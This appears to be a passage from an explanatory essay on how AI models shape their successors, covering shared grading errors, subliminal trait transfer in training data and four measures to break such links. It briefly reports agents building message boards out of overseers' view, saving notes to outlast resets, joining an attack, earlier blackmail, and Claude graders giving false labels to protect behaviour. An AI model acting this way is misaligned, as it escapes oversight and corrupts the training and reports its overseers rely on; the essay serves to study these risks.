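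Random choice is a demanding standard, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who misunderstand a question also tend to choose the same wrong answer. And if the official answer is wrong, good models will agree on an answer that is marked as a mistake.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. These figures account for accuracy and, on the second leaderboard, for other features such as size. The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even if they came from different companies. A client that chooses the two best models may therefore get a less independent check than from two weaker ones.

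Shared errors also affect the choice of a successor. Kim and colleagues found that a model whose answers served as the answer key overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong whenever they answered correctly where it had erred. A model that grades its proposed replacement could therefore underrate a better system, even if it has no goal of staying in use.

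### What can a model pass on to its successor?

Besides grading its successor, a model can influence it through AI research and development. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, so this too involved a model judging related models.

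The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review had become the slowest step in Anthropic's programming. Supervisors who can't keep up may approve work they don't understand, as a new magistrate might have signed whatever his clerk had drafted. But leading a project doesn't necessarily mean choosing what the next model will value. The 26 percent covers research of many kinds and doesn't show how much of it shaped the next Claude's behaviour.

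A model can also pass a trait to a successor through training data, even when the data seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a model to love cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed everything except numbers from its output. A second copy of the model, trained on those numbers, became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

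Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait through ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, had that copy write lists to train another fresh copy, and so on. When asked to choose an animal, the first model always named the owl. The next model named it 55.6 percent of the time, and the tenth generation still did 21.1 percent of the time. The original model never named it in 300 answers.

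Ordinary tests could miss remains of the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, the tenth-generation models did not mention owls in any of 180 answers. But their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the direction that training on owls had produced. When the researchers added this difference to the original model's activity, it named owls in about 19 percent of its answers, even without the opening instructions.

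The three lines of models in this experiment were not typical. The researchers chose two of them because the first model in each produced unusually many usable lists. In another line, the first model kept writing words instead of numbers, so little data got through the filter and the trait died out.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is reliable. LoRA saves computing power by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest when the added set was medium-sized, and disappeared when training changed all the weights. It also depended on using the same opening instructions in training and testing. One model named the wolf in 50 percent of answers with matching instructions and 13 percent without them, close to the 9 percent before training.

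If Nief and colleagues are right, this effect is less of a risk for a provider that trains its successors in full. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. These experiments used harmless preferences. They do not show that a preference for avoiding replacement would pass between models in the same way, or that any model has tried to pass one on.

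### Four ways to break the connection

A client or provider that wants a fresh start has four main options. They remove different things:

| Measure | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the memory | Notes and messages, if someone finds them all | The training that produced them |
| Install a new version from the same provider | Habits the provider has trained out | Notes, and some favouritism towards kin |
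| Install another provider's model | Most ties that depend on shared training | Notes and many shared errors |
| Ban models from judging or training kin | Favouritism in grading, and traits passed on in training | Notes, users' attachment and many shared errors |

**Clearing the memory.** OpenAI did something close to this by accident. The agents had used the software store to exchange messages in June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later OpenAI switched to a new copy of the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the experiments on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main board did not know an earlier board had existed.

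Erasing the messages still helped somewhat, because the new agents had to start again. A later group found the July board intact and adopted its method for proving who had written a message. But to prevent another board, OpenAI would have had to close the channel or change how its models behave. Researchers told METR that OpenAI's models had tended to build such boards since at least May.

Resetting individual agents did even less. It returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board, so some agents began to save copies of their notes there.

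**Replacing a model with a new version from the same provider** works if the provider has changed what caused the trouble, as Anthropic did when it trained blackmail out of its newer models. But different models from one provider can still cooperate. Most of the attackers were copies of a different model from GPT-5.6 Sol, but copies of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same board and joined the attack.

A new version may also have learned from the old one. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model. METR's investigation did not cover whether that model had already produced training data for others. If it had, shutting it down and encrypting it would not have removed what its successors had learned. Li and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring because bias was much weaker between different series from one provider than within a series. But the judges from the other series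 were also older and less capable, which may have affected the result.

Cost aside, switching to **another provider's model** is the best-supported way to stop hidden traits from being passed on. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that every attempt to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between Qwen and OLMo, two unrelated model families, failed in both directions. For example, a Qwen model named tigers less often after training on lists from a tiger-loving OLMo model.

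Traits can still pass between model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports training a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same million lists of numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The newly trained Qwen model then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. The Llama model did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. The paper also cites research in which traits crossed between families more easily when the training data were ordinary text instead of numbers. A company that trains a new provider's model on the old model's reports and letters would be using ordinary text.

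The old model's notes also stay behind, whereas a Soviet secretary's clients often moved with him. The new model may treat a mistaken note about a dishonest garage as fact.

**A ban on judging or training kin** is the only one of the four aimed directly at influence over successors. It would stop Claude models from grading the conversations that train later Claudes. When grading these, they have sometimes given false labels to protect a kind of behaviour. The ban would also have stopped METR from using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of other OpenAI agents. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its confidential records, or METR would have had to read far fewer of them.

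A full ban on training with a provider's own models' output would be even harder. Competitors may also forbid the provider to use their models' output, as OpenAI's terms do, so it would have to rely much more on text written by people.

A provider could apply the ban only where bias is most likely. Li and colleagues found little favouritism on mathematical questions and more on writing and programming, where several answers may be good. They also reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3 by using a separate set of examples to adjust a judge's scores. Corrections like this require people to judge some of the answers first.

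Any such ban also requires someone to know which models are related. The Qing ministry could consult examination records, but most AI providers do not disclose what they trained their models on. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.
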